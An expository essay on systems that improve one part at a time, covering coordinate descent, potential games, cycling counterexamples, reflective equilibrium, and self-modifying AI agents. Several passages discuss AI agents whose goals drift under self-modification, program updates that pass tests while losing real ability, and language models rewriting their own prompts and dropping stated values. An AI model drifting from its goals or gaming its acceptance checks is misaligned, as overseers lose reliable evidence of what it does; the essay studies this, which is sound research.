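# Self-modification part by part: when goals settle, cycle or drift

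## What it means for a system to improve its parts in turn

A system improves part by part when it changes one component at a time and the other components, as they currently stand, determine whether the change counts as an improvement. Numerical programs solve equations this way, adjusting one unknown while holding the others fixed. Two competing firms do it when each sets its output in response to the other's. Someone thinking about ethics may drop a principle because it conflicts with a firm judgement about a case, and later drop a judgement because it conflicts with a principle that has otherwise worked well. AI developers now build software agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code, and sometimes the evaluator that grades the rewrites.

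The process is hard to predict because a change to one part alters how the next part is scored. A hundred steps can each count as progress and still leave the system where it started, or much worse off. This could not happen if one fixed measure applied to every change, because a long run of improvements would then itself be an improvement. Whether the process settles, and whether the system still pursues its original goal when it does, depends on how the scores relate to each other and on some procedural details that seem minor.

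### Parts, scores, turns and an acceptance rule

We can write the system as a list of parts x₁, …, xₙ. A part is anything that can change while the others stay fixed, such as the weights of a neural network, a written set of principles, or a suite of tests. Each part has a score, a number uᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) that rates a proposed value of part i given the current state of the others. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, uses the same set-up in terms of games and losses (a loss is a score with its sign reversed, so lower is better). He points out that the "players" in such a game can be internal components of a single system as well as separate agents. Sometimes a single function of the whole system rises whenever any part improves by its own score. This function gives the parts a shared measure, which game theorists call a potential, but often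 no such function exists.

The parts also need an order of turns. The simplest setting for this is coordinate descent, which minimises a function by adjusting one variable or block of variables at a time. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Wright, 2015) describes the usual orders, which are a fixed rotation, a random draw, or any sequence that gives every variable a turn within a set number of steps. A sweep is one round in which every part has had its turn. On its turn, a part can jump straight to its best response, the value that scores highest while the others stay as they are, or move only a short way towards it.

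The system also needs a rule for accepting changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one for agents whose language model is fixed but whose prompts, code and tools can change. The current agent proposes modifications, and a validation set tests them. A candidate that passes becomes the next agent, and if none passes, the current agent stays in place. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the decision to a function V(p, q) that always returns either 1, to replace program p with program q, or 0, to keep p. If changes stop under either rule, there may be no better version. But Cai and colleagues stress that the agent may instead rarely generate good candidates, or the tests may supply too little evidence to approve one.

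The set-up also includes the range of possible changes, which can itself change over time. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents, argues that self-modification has diminishing returns if the set of changes the agent can make is fixed and quality has an upper limit. An agent whose rewrites keep enlarging that set may keep improving, even if the underlying model's weights never change.

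### Three instances

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the changeable parts of an AI agent into the model, its prompts and memory, its tools, and the architecture that connects them. It still describes fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration. Two especially important parts here are the policy, which picks actions or writes answers, and the evaluator, which scores them. The policy's score comes from the evaluator, but the evaluator's own score must come from somewhere else, such as its agreement with human labels.

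In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system of this sort, in which coding agents evolve alongside the reviewer that grades their patches. They note that earlier self-improving agents kept the evaluation criterion fixed outside the loop. In their system, a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a fixed set of labelled examples. Such a set is an anchor, a standard that the process uses to check changes but cannot alter.

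Principles and particular judgements are another pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method of adjusting each to the other until they agree, so each side's score is roughly its fit with the other. A generator and a discriminator compete instead. The generator is a network that makes images, the discriminator is a network that learns to tell them from real ones, and one network's gain is the other's loss. The formal description covers all of these pairs, but pairs whose parts are adjusted to agree probably behave differently from pairs whose parts compete.

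### How the process can turn out

The process may settle at a fixed point, a state that another sweep leaves unchanged. It may cycle, which I use in Letcher's sense to mean that it stays within bounds without ever settling, whether or not it repeats exactly. Or it may run away, with some quantity growing without bound.

Settling can be bad news. Letcher constructs a two-part system in which every algorithm must meet one of four ends:

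- the losses of both parts grow without limit;
- the system comes to rest at a point from which a small move in any direction would help both parts;
- it halts at a point where at least one part still has an improvement available;
- it cycles.

A designer who knows only that the process has converged cannot tell whether it stopped at one of the two unwanted resting places on that list.

Drift is not among the four, because the loss functions in that construction never change. A system drifts when its objective moves away from where it began and does not return, even though each step passes the evaluation in use at the time. This becomes possible once the parts being modified include whatever encodes the goal, such as the evaluator or the principles. Drift can also overlap with the other outcomes, since a system may drift for a long time and then settle far from its start.

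### An example with two numbers

Suppose the system consists of two numbers, x and y, and that a and b are constants. Part x has the score −(x − ay)² and part y has the score −(y − bx)², so the highest possible score for each is 0. Setting x to ay gives x that score, and then setting y to bx gives y the same score. This is the Gauss–Seidel method for linear equations, which, as Wright explains, adjusts each variable so that its own equation holds.

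After one sweep, y has become b times a times its old value. After t sweeps it is (ab)ᵗ times its starting value, so the product ab determines everything. Here is y over four sweeps from a start of 8:

| ab | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | settles at 0 |
| −1 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 | 8 | cycles |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | stays put, if nothing disturbs it |
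| 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | runs away |

In the flipping case, take a = 1 and b = −1. From y = 8, part x moves to 8 and has a perfect score of 0. The best value for y is now −8, so y moves 16 units and its score rises from −256 to 0. But this leaves x 16 units from its own best value, and its score falls from 0 to −256. When x then moves to −8, its score returns to 0 and y's falls to −256. Each part makes the best move available to it, but in doing so creates the same shortfall in the other part that it removed from its own score.

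When ab = 2, each part also gets a perfect score on its own turn, so the individual scores don't show that both numbers double every sweep. After ten sweeps, the numbers are 1,024 times as large.

With ab = 1, every state on the line x = ay is a fixed point, so nothing pulls the system back if an error moves it along the line. Suppose each sweep leaves a small random error in y, of typical size s, too small for the acceptance rule to catch. If ab were 0.5, each later sweep would halve the old errors, and y would hover around 0 with a typical deviation of about 1.15s. With ab = 1, the old errors persist and add up to a random walk, whose typical distance from the start after t sweeps is s√t, which is 10s after 100 sweeps and 100s after 10,000. An unbiased walk along a line still crosses its starting point now and then, so it is a borderline case of drift. If the errors have even a slight bias,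 averaging m per sweep, the displacement grows like mt and the walk eventually leaves its starting point for good.

Shorter steps fix some of these problems. If y moves only halfway to its best response, then with ab = −1 it goes from 8 to 0 in a single sweep and stays there. With ab = 2 it goes from 8 to 12 and then to 18, so it still escapes, but more slowly. Economists explain price swings in farm goods with the cobweb model, which is related to the flipping case. A high price leads farmers to plant heavily, which causes a glut and a low price the year after. Farmers who average over several years' prices are in effect taking shorter steps, and the swings shrink.

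### From two numbers to real parts

Real parts seldom respond linearly, but a smooth response is nearly linear close to a fixed point. Its slope there is its derivative, the rate at which the response changes per small change in its input, and these slopes replace a and b. *Stability of Cournot duopoly games with isoelastic demands and quadratic costs* (2021) applies this to two firms that set their output in turn. One sweep multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by the product of the two firms' slopes, and the equilibrium is stable if that product is strictly between −1 and 1.

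That test covers only small disturbances. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) contains a case with large jumps. One player splits 70 units between two options, while the other puts a single unit on one of them. When they take turns playing exact best responses, the second player switches options every time and the pair enters a strict two-cycle.

With many parts, the test for convergence uses eigenvalues instead of a single product of slopes. An eigenvalue is the factor by which an update stretches or shrinks the state along a particular direction. If it is complex, the update also rotates the state. In the two-number example, the eigenvalues of a sweep are 0 and ab. *Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (2009) proves that, for a family of games with linear responses, best-response updating converges if and only if every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1.

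In many learning systems, each part follows its gradient rather than computing a best response. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the part's score with respect to its own adjustable numbers, and it points in the direction of steepest improvement. A critical point is a state where all these gradients are zero, so parts that follow them stop moving.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no part can raise its own score by changing alone. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) explains that every local Nash equilibrium (one where no small solo change helps) is a critical point. Not every critical point is a local Nash equilibrium, because the gradient can also be zero at a minimum of the score. An equilibrium also doesn't have to attract other states. In the two-number example, x = y = 0 is a Nash equilibrium for every value of ab, but when ab = 2, starting from any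 nonzero y leads away from it.

### Stopping, and stopping at the original goal

Suppose that y encodes the system's goal and starts at the value the designers intended. With ab = 0.5, the process reliably settles at 0, whether y began at 8 or at −300, so the property that makes it converge also erases the goal. With ab = 1, the original goal survives, but only until errors occur. For the process to converge and also keep the goal, something outside it has to hold the target in place. If a = 1, b = 0.5 and y is set to bx + 4 on its turn, the constant 4 holds the target at 8, so the process settles there and returns to it after a disturbance.

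*SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for recursive self-improvement, uses a similar recurrence. It models expected drift in each cycle as L times the sum of the previous cycle's drift and the average gain in quality, μ. For L below 1, drift levels off at Lμ/(1 − L). This limit is μ when L is 0.5 and 9μ when L is 0.9, so drift can level off and still be large. At L = 1, drift grows by μ every cycle. The linear form is a modelling assumption, and real systems may not follow it.

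Even with an acceptance rule, a system can stop changing without having kept its goal. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of program updates that all pass a time-limited test because each one raises the measured score, even though each one also reduces the number of tasks the program can really solve.

Experiments also show that the two questions can have different answers. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), try out the new version, and either adopt it or declare the work finished. Over 54 runs, two Claude models stopped in all 18 of theirs. GPT-4o stopped in one run of nine, and when Stroganov extended one of its other runs to 101 rounds, it still had not finished. In one run, Gemini-3 Pro, instructed to make itself happier, cycled loosely through personas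 such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, which came back every four or five rounds.

The runs that stopped were not always the ones that kept their stated values. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run stopped after six rewrites with an eight-word prompt that no longer contained words about helpfulness or uncertainty. The GPT-4o run that never stopped kept its words about honesty, clarity and curiosity throughout. These results describe only the wording of the prompts, which may not reflect how the models behave. Stroganov had a blind judge compare answers from before and after 20 of GPT-4o's supposed improvements, and the judge could not reliably prefer either version in any of the 20 cases.

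## Parts that share one measure: why taking turns usually converges, and how it can still fail

Part-by-part change is easiest to analyse when every part is judged by the same function of the whole system. Block coordinate descent works this way, and an agent whose prompts, tools and code must all pass the same unchanging validation set comes close. The value of the shared function then settles under very weak conditions, but the state of the system may not. Nobody showed until 2020 that the state can fail to settle even when the function is smooth, bowl-shaped and depends on only two numbers.

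Most papers in this field write the shared measure as a function f to be minimized, so from here on a lower value of f is better.

### Why the value settles

*Lectures on optimization* (2026) gives a typical use of taking turns. Someone has noisy measurements of a large table of numbers and believes that the table is the product of two much thinner ones, U and V. Solving for both together is hard, but when either one is held fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best choice of the other. Each turn lowers the same measure, the squared mismatch with the measurements, which can't go below zero.

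A sequence of numbers that never rises and has a floor must converge, so the value of f settles. This holds whether f is smooth or jagged, whatever the order of turns, and whether each part takes its best response or merely some improvement. The floor also limits the total gain. If f starts at 10 and can't fall below 0, at most 1,000 turns can lower f by 0.01 or more. A run of strict improvements can't lead back to an earlier state, so if the system has only finitely many possible states, the changes must stop.

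None of this guarantees a good final value. Such a guarantee usually requires f to be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *Lectures on optimization* proves that the value converges to the minimum if f is smooth and convex and the state stays within bounds. With D parts, the remaining gap after N sweeps is at most roughly a constant times D²/N. Each sweep has D turns, so the bound on the number of turns needed for a given accuracy grows like D³. If the part is chosen at random each turn, the bound grows only in proportion to D. These are worst-case bounds, and many problems converge faster.

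### Testing for a shared measure

A system built around one objective already has a shared measure. Often, though, each part has its own score, and it isn't obvious whether a common function underlies them. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley worked out the theory of such functions in 1996, for what they called potential games. In the strict version, whenever one part changes alone, the common function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that part's score. A looser version requires only that the two rise together, which is enough for the argument about the value.

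For smooth scores there is a simple test of the strict version. The derivative of uᵢ with respect to xᵢ is part i's incentive to move. Differentiating again with respect to xⱼ shows how much part j's position alters that incentive. A strict potential exists exactly when this influence is the same in both directions, for every pair of parts and at every state:

∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

A potential P requires this because part i's incentive must equal ∂P/∂xᵢ and part j's must equal ∂P/∂xⱼ, and differentiating P by both variables gives the same result in either order.

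In the lecture slides *Potential Games*, Yildiz (2024) applies the test to firms that choose how much to produce. The price p depends on total output Q, and firm i produces qᵢ. Firm i's side of the equation is p′(Q) + qᵢp″(Q). Firms can produce different amounts, so the two sides always match only if p″ is zero, meaning that price falls in a straight line as output rises. Firms that set prices instead pass the test only if demand is linear and symmetric, so that each firm's price affects the other's sales equally. It would therefore be rather unusual for scores that nobody designed to fit together to have a strict potential.

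In the example with two numbers, where x's target is ay and y's target is bx, the two cross-derivatives are 2a and 2b. If a = b, they match, and the shared cost is f = x² + y² − 2axy. If a and b differ but have the same sign, multiplying x's score by b/a makes them match. This rescaling doesn't affect which changes are improvements, so the value argument still applies.

If a and b have opposite signs, no shared measure exists even in the looser sense. In the flipping case, where a = 1 and b = −1, the state moves through (8, 8), (8, −8), (−8, −8) and (−8, 8), then returns to (8, 8). The part that moves gains 256 each time, so the gains around the loop add up to 1,024, but the net change in any function of the state would be zero.

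The process can still converge without a shared measure. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, each move in a trip round the same four states still raises the mover's score from −144 to −16, so again there can be no shared measure. But ab is −0.25, and the parts settle at 0 if each moves to its exact best response. If they instead accept any improvement, they can cycle forever, which a shared measure would rule out.

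Taking turns can still fail to converge if the shared measure has no lower bound. With a = b = 2, the cross-derivatives match and f = x² + y² − 4xy. Along the line x = y, f equals −2x², so it can fall without limit. Starting from y = 8, part x moves to 16 and f is −192. Then y moves to 32 and f is −768, and x moves to 64 and f is −3,072. Every turn improves the measure both parts share, and the part that moves always lands at twice the other's value. When a = b lies strictly between −1 and 1, f has its minimum at x = y = 0 and the process converges there. At a = b = 1, f becomes (x − y)², so every state on the line x = y is equally good, which is why nothing pulled the state back along that line after a disturbance.

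### What it takes for the state to settle

As the value settles, the gains shrink toward zero, but the changes to the parts may not shrink with them. Where the measure is almost flat, a part can change a lot for a tiny gain. Most of the theory consists of extra assumptions that rule this out.

One such assumption is that each part always has a single best response. The optimisation researcher Dimitri Bertsekas proved that if f is smooth and every part's minimum is unique, every accumulation point is critical (also called stationary). An accumulation point is one that the state keeps coming back to ever more closely. *Coupled Tensor-Tensor Completion Method with Applications in Drug Repurposing* (2026) applies this theorem to a problem in data analysis.

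To see why uniqueness matters, suppose the state keeps returning close to some point z just before part 1's turn. The gains shrink towards zero, so part 1 can gain nothing at z. If its value at z is its only best response there, its turn leaves the state close to z. Part 2 then also takes its turn close to z, and the same reasoning applies to each part in the sweep, so no part can gain at z. But if part 1 had a second, equally good value, its turn could move the state far from z, and the other parts might never take a turn near z.

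With two parts, the argument works even if best responses are not unique. The part that has just moved is at its best response, and the part about to move has almost nothing to gain. With three parts, the one that is neither the last to move nor the next may still have something to gain.

Even with uniqueness, the theorem allows several accumulation points. According to *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models* (2025), when the stationary points in a class of statistical fitting methods are isolated from each other, either the state converges or its accumulation points form a finite cycle on which f is constant. Uniqueness then rules out the cycle, so the state converges.

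Another approach is to penalise each part for moving. *Proximal alternating minimization and projection methods for nonconvex problems* (Attouch, Bolte and colleagues, 2008) studies two parts that take turns minimising f plus a proximal term, which is the squared length of the move divided by 2λ. Staying put carries no penalty, so a part moves only if f falls by at least as much as the penalty. The squared lengths of all the moves therefore add up to no more than 2λ times the total possible fall in f. If f starts at 10 and can't go below 0, and λ is 1, that limit is 20, so there can be at most 20 moves of length 1 or more, and at most 2,000 of length 0.1 or more.

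So the steps shrink to zero, but this doesn't guarantee convergence. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have squares that add up to about 1.64, but the steps themselves add up to infinity, so a state could keep moving for ever, more and more slowly, without settling.

The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, KL for short, rules that out. It limits how flat f can be near a critical point without already being at the critical value. In its most common form it requires

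slope of f ≥ c × gᶿ

where g is the remaining gap between f and its value at the critical point, c is a positive constant, and θ is at least ½ and less than 1. In outline, and ignoring a shift of one turn, the proof goes as follows. A proximal step of length s lowers f by at least a multiple of s². The step is also at least a multiple of the slope, and so of gᶿ. Putting these together, the fall in f is at least a multiple of s × gᶿ, which means that s is at most a multiple of the fall in g divided by gᶿ. *Convergence Rates for the Alternating Minimization Algorithm* (2026) proves a short inequality that bounds the sum of such terms by g₀¹⁻ᶿ/(1 − θ), where g₀ is the gap at the start. The whole path therefore has finite length, and a path of finite length must end somewhere.

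Attouch and colleagues conclude that under KL the state either diverges to infinity or converges to a critical point. The penalty can be arbitrarily weak, as long as it doesn't shrink to zero over time. KL holds for any function made from finitely many polynomial pieces, which includes many functions minimized in practice. The result doesn't establish whether the critical point is a good one.

These proofs also assume that each step lowers f. Learning systems usually estimate f from a random sample of the data, called a mini-batch, so a step can raise f instead. *A Mini-Batch Counterexample to Last-Iterate Convergence in Definable Optimization* (2026) constructs a case where such steps keep the state moving back and forth forever, even though the functions belong to the well-behaved family for which KL-type results hold. With probability one, the state comes arbitrarily close to every point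 between −1 and 1 again and again. An acceptance test that samples its tasks has the same weakness in principle, although the paper's example is contrived.

Some problems converge without a penalty because of their geometry. *Lectures on optimization* discusses two parts that each choose a point from their own convex set to minimize the squared distance between the two points. Each turn is then a projection, in which a part moves to the point in its set nearest the other part's point. Suppose one set is the horizontal axis and the other is the line y = x. From (8, 8) the nearest point on the axis is (8, 0), and from there the nearest point on the line is (4, 4), so every sweep halves the distance to the crossing at (0, 0). In general, if the sets have any points in common, no projection takes the state further from any of them, so the state can't circle among several solutions and converges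 to one.

### A joint change that neither part can begin

Jack Warga's example shows what can go wrong when the cost has a sharp crease. Shi, Tu and colleagues (2017), in *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms*, give the function as

f(x, y) = |x − y| − min(x, y)

The function f(x, y) = |x − y| − min(x, y) is convex but has a crease along the line x = y. If both numbers must lie between 0 and 1, the best state is (1, 1), where f is −1. Suppose the parts start at (0, 0), where f is 0. Raising x alone to 0.1 increases the mismatch |x − y| to 0.1 and leaves min(x, y) at 0, so f rises to 0.1. The same is true for y. Neither part can lower f alone, although raising both to 0.1 would lower it to −0.1.

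Each part's unique best response here is to match the other. From any start, the first part to move jumps to the other's starting value, and both parts stay there. The theorem about accumulation points doesn't help, because its last step relies on f being smooth. When f is smooth, a state that no part can improve alone has zero slope in every direction, but at a crease, a function can rise along both axes and still fall along the diagonal.

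This is common in software. If one program writes dates in an old format and another reads them in that format, changing either program alone breaks the system. An acceptance rule that tests one change at a time will reject both halves of a good upgrade.

The direction of the crease matters too. Shi and colleagues rotate the function |x| + 2|y|, whose minimum is at (0, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, block coordinate descent gets stuck at any point (c, c) where c isn't zero, but after an 18-degree rotation it finds the minimum. According to *Lectures on optimization*, creases also don't stop the method from reaching the minimum if each crease involves only one part, as with a cost f(x, y) + |x| + |y| where f is smooth and convex.

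Rounding off the crease removes the trap, but progress can still be slow. For example, the function 100(x − y)² − x − y, again with both numbers between 0 and 1, is smooth, and each part's best response is to go 0.005 above the other. From (0, 0), the parts climb by 0.005 a turn and take 201 turns to reach (1, 1), which they could have reached in a single joint move. If the coupling is tight enough, the steps are so small that an observer could easily think the parts had stopped.

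### Six corners of a cube

In 1973 the mathematician Michael Powell found a smooth function for which taking turns goes round and round. Powell (1973), in *On search directions for minimization algorithms*, describes search paths that approach a closed loop on which the slope never comes near zero. The best-known example has three parts:

f(x, y, z) = −xy − yz − zx + (|x| − 1)₊² + (|y| − 1)₊² + (|z| − 1)₊²

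The subscript + means that a negative number counts as zero, so the penalty applies only to the amount by which a coordinate's size exceeds 1. The other terms favor coordinates with the same sign.

Each part's best response depends only on the sum of the other two, s. If s is positive, the best response is 1 + s/2. If s is negative, it is −1 + s/2. If s is exactly zero, every value from −1 to 1 is equally good. Let e be a small positive number and start at (−1 − e, 1 + e/2, −1 − e/4). For x, the sum of the others is e/4, which is barely positive, and so x crosses from just below −1 to 1 + e/8. The remaining turns follow in the same way:

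| Turn | Part that moves | New state | Nearest corner | Fall in f, to leading order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (−1 − e, 1 + e/2, −1 − e/4) | (−1, 1, −1) | |
| 1 | x | (1 + e/8, 1 + e/2, −1 − e/4) | (1, 1, −1) | e/2 |
| 2 | y | (1 + e/8, −1 − e/16, −1 − e/4) | (1, −1, −1) | e/4 |
| 3 | z | (1 + e/8, −1 − e/16, 1 + e/32) | (1, −1, 1) | e/8 |
| 4 | x | (−1 − e/64, −1 − e/16, 1 + e/32) | (−1, −1, 1) | e/16 |
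| 5 | y | (−1 − e/64, 1 + e/128, 1 + e/32) | (−1, 1, 1) | e/32 |
| 6 | z | (−1 − e/64, 1 + e/128, −1 − e/256) | (−1, 1, −1) | e/64 |

After six turns the system is back at the first corner, with e/64 in place of e, and every later lap has the same shape. *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* (2020) works through the same steps for a version with 0.1 in place of 1 and finds the same factor of 1/64. With e = 0.01, f starts at about 1.0102 and approaches 1. It falls by about 0.01 over the infinite run, while every turn moves a coordinate by more than 2.

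Much larger gains are available all along. At each of these six corners, one coordinate has a different sign from the other two. Near (1, 1, −1) it is z. Since x and y add up to about 2, z could move to 2 and lower f by about 5. But it is y's turn, and because x and z nearly cancel, y gains only about e/4 by crossing to −1. This makes x the odd one out and leaves z with almost nothing to gain. Then z crosses over for a gain of about e/8, which makes y the odd one out. At each step, the large gain is available to the part that moves right after the current one, and the current move removes it.

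The moving part has a unique best response at every state the system visits, but not at the corners those states approach, which is where the theorem requires one. At the corners, s is zero and every choice from −1 to 1 is equally good for the moving part. The part therefore makes each crossing for an advantage that shrinks toward zero.

Accounts of this example often misdescribe the other two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Wright calls them minimisers, and *Non-convergence and Cycling*, a section of an online book, says that f has its global minimum there. In fact f has no global minimum, because when x = y = z = t and t is at least 1, f equals 3 − 6t, which falls without limit as t grows. The loop doesn't depend on f being unbounded below. If each coordinate had to stay between −2 and 2, f would have its minimum at (2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, −2), and starting from a small e, the path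 in the table would be the same.

Wright notes that the loop is fragile. In the starting state, y's excess over 1 is twice z's, and the pattern needs this ratio of 2 to recur every turn. A small error in the ratio roughly doubles each time. If the ratio starts at 2.02, the eighth turn leaves y on the same side as x. On the ninth, x and y add up to about 2, so z moves to 2. All three coordinates are then positive, and they grow without limit. The disturbance therefore stops the cycling but doesn't produce convergence, unless something else bounds the coordinates. Not all such loops are this fragile. *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* mentions that one of Powell's other examples survives small perturbations.

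### Circling among equally good states

Powell's function isn't convex, and it needs three parts. For a long time nobody knew whether a smooth convex function with two parts could also keep the state moving forever. Bolte and Pauwels (2020) constructed one that does in *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization*, and it can have any chosen number of continuous derivatives.

Its minimisers fill a square whose corners are (¼, ¼), (¼, −¼), (−¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¼). Around the square lies an infinite series of nested contours, curves along which f is constant. Bolte and Pauwels start from polygons that shrink towards the square, each rotated 90 degrees from the one before, and then prove that a smooth convex function can have rounded versions of them as its contours. Each polygon has one vertex where f changes only horizontally or only vertically, so one coordinate is already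 at its best response and the other isn't. The construction places these vertices so that each turn leads from one to the next.

The first states, to three decimals, are

(1, 0.667) → (−0.542, 0.667) → (−0.542, −0.475) → (0.433, −0.475) → (0.433, 0.405)

The state goes round the square, closing in on one corner after another. The value of f converges to its minimum, as theory guarantees for smooth convex functions. But every move crosses from one side of the square to the other, so no move is shorter than ½. The best response is unique at each state along the way but not in the limit, where every point on an edge of the square is a minimiser and the moving part could stop anywhere along that edge.

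The theorem about accumulation points still holds here, because the path's four accumulation points, the corners, are all stationary. The path also succeeds by the standard of f, since each corner is as good as any state can be. But the continued movement between corners matters if the state contains something that f doesn't measure, because a shared measure can settle only the features of the system that it distinguishes. Suppose the two numbers describe an agent's habits, and f measures only how well it does its tasks. An observer who watched only f would see a system that had finished improving, while its habits kept swinging from one extreme to the other.

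The usual guarantees also fail to cover this function for another reason. Bolte and Pauwels show that a smooth convex function can fail to satisfy KL, however many continuous derivatives it has. Their examples rely on contours whose curvature keeps oscillating as they approach the minimisers, which seems unlikely in a cost written for a practical purpose. Long flat regions of nearly equivalent states are much more ordinary. Factorising a table into U and V produces one, because doubling U and halving V leaves the product unchanged.

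### Which repair cures which failure

The usual repairs are to pick the next part at random, to add a proximal term, or to take a short step along the gradient in place of a full best response. They do different things in the three examples:

| Example | Random order | Proximal term | Short gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warga | no help | no help | no help |
| Powell | ends the loop | ends the loop | end the loop |
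| Bolte–Pauwels | same path, with pauses | ends the long jumps; the state converges if KL also holds | the state converges, with probability one, if the order is random |

None of the three works on Warga's example, because no change to a single part lowers f. Which part goes first therefore makes no difference, and a penalty for moving only adds to the reason to stay put. Shi and colleagues warn that this failure can occur with every update rule in their primer. The system needs to be able to change both parts at once or to be divided into parts differently.

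Choosing parts in random order ends Powell's loop after three turns on average, because near each corner there is a one-in-three chance of drawing the odd one out, which breaks the loop. Choosing the part with the steepest slope, another rule that Shi and colleagues describe, ends it at once. Random order doesn't help with Bolte and Pauwels's function. With only two parts, each draw picks either the part that was due to move next or the part that just moved, which is already at its best response and stays where it is. The state therefore follows the same path but takes longer.

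A proximal term stops Powell's loop by penalizing large moves. With λ = 1 and e = 0.01, x moves by less than 0.01 on the first turn, since a move of two units would incur a penalty of 2 and gain about 0.005. This leaves y's large gain available, so on its turn y goes from 1.005 to −1, and all three coordinates are negative. Shi and colleagues write that proximal and gradient-type steps converge on Powell's example, but on the function as he wrote it, the state leaves the loop and the coordinates then grow without bound. The coordinates therefore have to be bounded as well. *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* keeps them inside a box. It proves that with a penalty on large moves, and with every part getting a turn within some fixed number of turns, the steps shrink to zero and every accumulation point is stationary.

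A weaker penalty takes only a little longer to stop the cycling. The gains in Powell's loop fall by a factor of 64 with every lap, so a penalty 64 times weaker allows just one more lap. This is why a penalty too small to notice in normal operation can still prevent endless cycling.

In Bolte and Pauwels's example, adding a proximal term must also end the jumps across the square, because it forces the moves to shrink. Shrinking moves don't guarantee that the state converges, though. The convergence theorem of Attouch and colleagues also requires the KL property, which a smooth convex function may lack.

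Gradient steps have broader guarantees than exact best responses. *A flexible block-coordinate forward-backward algorithm for non-smooth and non-convex optimization* (Briceño-Arias, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence to a critical point under KL, even when several parts move at once and some move more often than others, as long as each part moves at least once per cycle. The cost may have creases if each crease belongs to one part. The paper also reports that earlier work proved that the state converges with probability one for random orders, but only for convex functions. That earlier result covers Bolte and Pauwels's example.

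The steps have to be short. Bolte and Pauwels show that following the full gradient fails on a similar function if each step goes to the lowest point along its line. Near their special vertices the gradient points along one axis, so a step to the lowest point is the same long jump as a best response.

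## Principles and judgements revised in turn: reflective equilibrium

People who revise their principles to fit their judgements about cases, and their judgements to fit their principles, are also revising a system part by part. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which the two agree, and often for the process of reaching it. This process is unusual because the parts being revised are the person's own values, so there may be no separate goal to judge the changes by.

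Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s to justify rules of inference. If a rule permits an inference that we can't accept, we change the rule, but if we can't give up the rule, we reject the inference. John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted people to begin with their considered judgements, which exclude, for example, those they hold without confidence or formed while upset. When a judgement clashes with an appealing principle, a person can change the principle or give up the judgement. Informal accounts rarely explain how to choose between the two.

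### A formal version

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into a computer model. The model pairs a person's commitments C, the sentences they accept, with a theory T, a set of principles. A fixed set of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The model scores the pair on three measures, each with a maximum of 1. N is the number of sentences under discussion, not counting their negations.

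- Account is A = 1 − (d/N)², where d measures the mismatch between theory and commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to d, and each implication on which the person has no view adds 0.3.
- Systematicity is S = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences they imply, including themselves. It rewards theories that get a lot out of a few principles.
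- Faithfulness is F = 1 − (e/N)², where e is the number of initial commitments that the person has since dropped or reversed. New commitments don't count against it.

The achievement function combines them:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

The three weights add up to 1. The person starts from the initial commitments, C₀. They first pick the theory with the highest Z given the current commitments, then pick the commitments with the highest Z given that theory. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything.

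In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) applies the model to four sentences from the debate about trolley cases. Three are the judgements the person starts with: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The fourth is the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. It implies the first and third judgements and contradicts the second.

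Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. With these weights, Z is 0.942 if the person adopts the principle as the whole theory, and 0.909 if they list the three judgements as separate principles. So the person adopts the principle, and in the next step accepts that the bystander may not divert the trolley. This raises Z to 0.994, and the process stops.

With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the same person keeps all three judgements and rejects the principle, because the list of judgements now scores 0.946 and the principle 0.926. The weights therefore determine whether a person gives up the principle or a judgement that conflicts with it, and the process never revises them. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights should be fixed by the method, depend on the topic or be up to the person.

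### Why the revisions stop

Changing the theory doesn't affect faithfulness, and changing the commitments doesn't affect systematicity. Each part is therefore revised according to only two of the three terms, but the third stays constant during that part's turn, so a step that is best for one part is also best for Z. Z can never fall because it is a shared measure in the strict sense.

The state settles too, because there are finitely many states and every change raises Z. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or take no view, so seven sentences allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments, and the number of theories is also finite. Every change raises Z because the person keeps the current option whenever it ties for the best. Without this rule, the process could move endlessly among equally good states.

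### One starting point, two opposite ends

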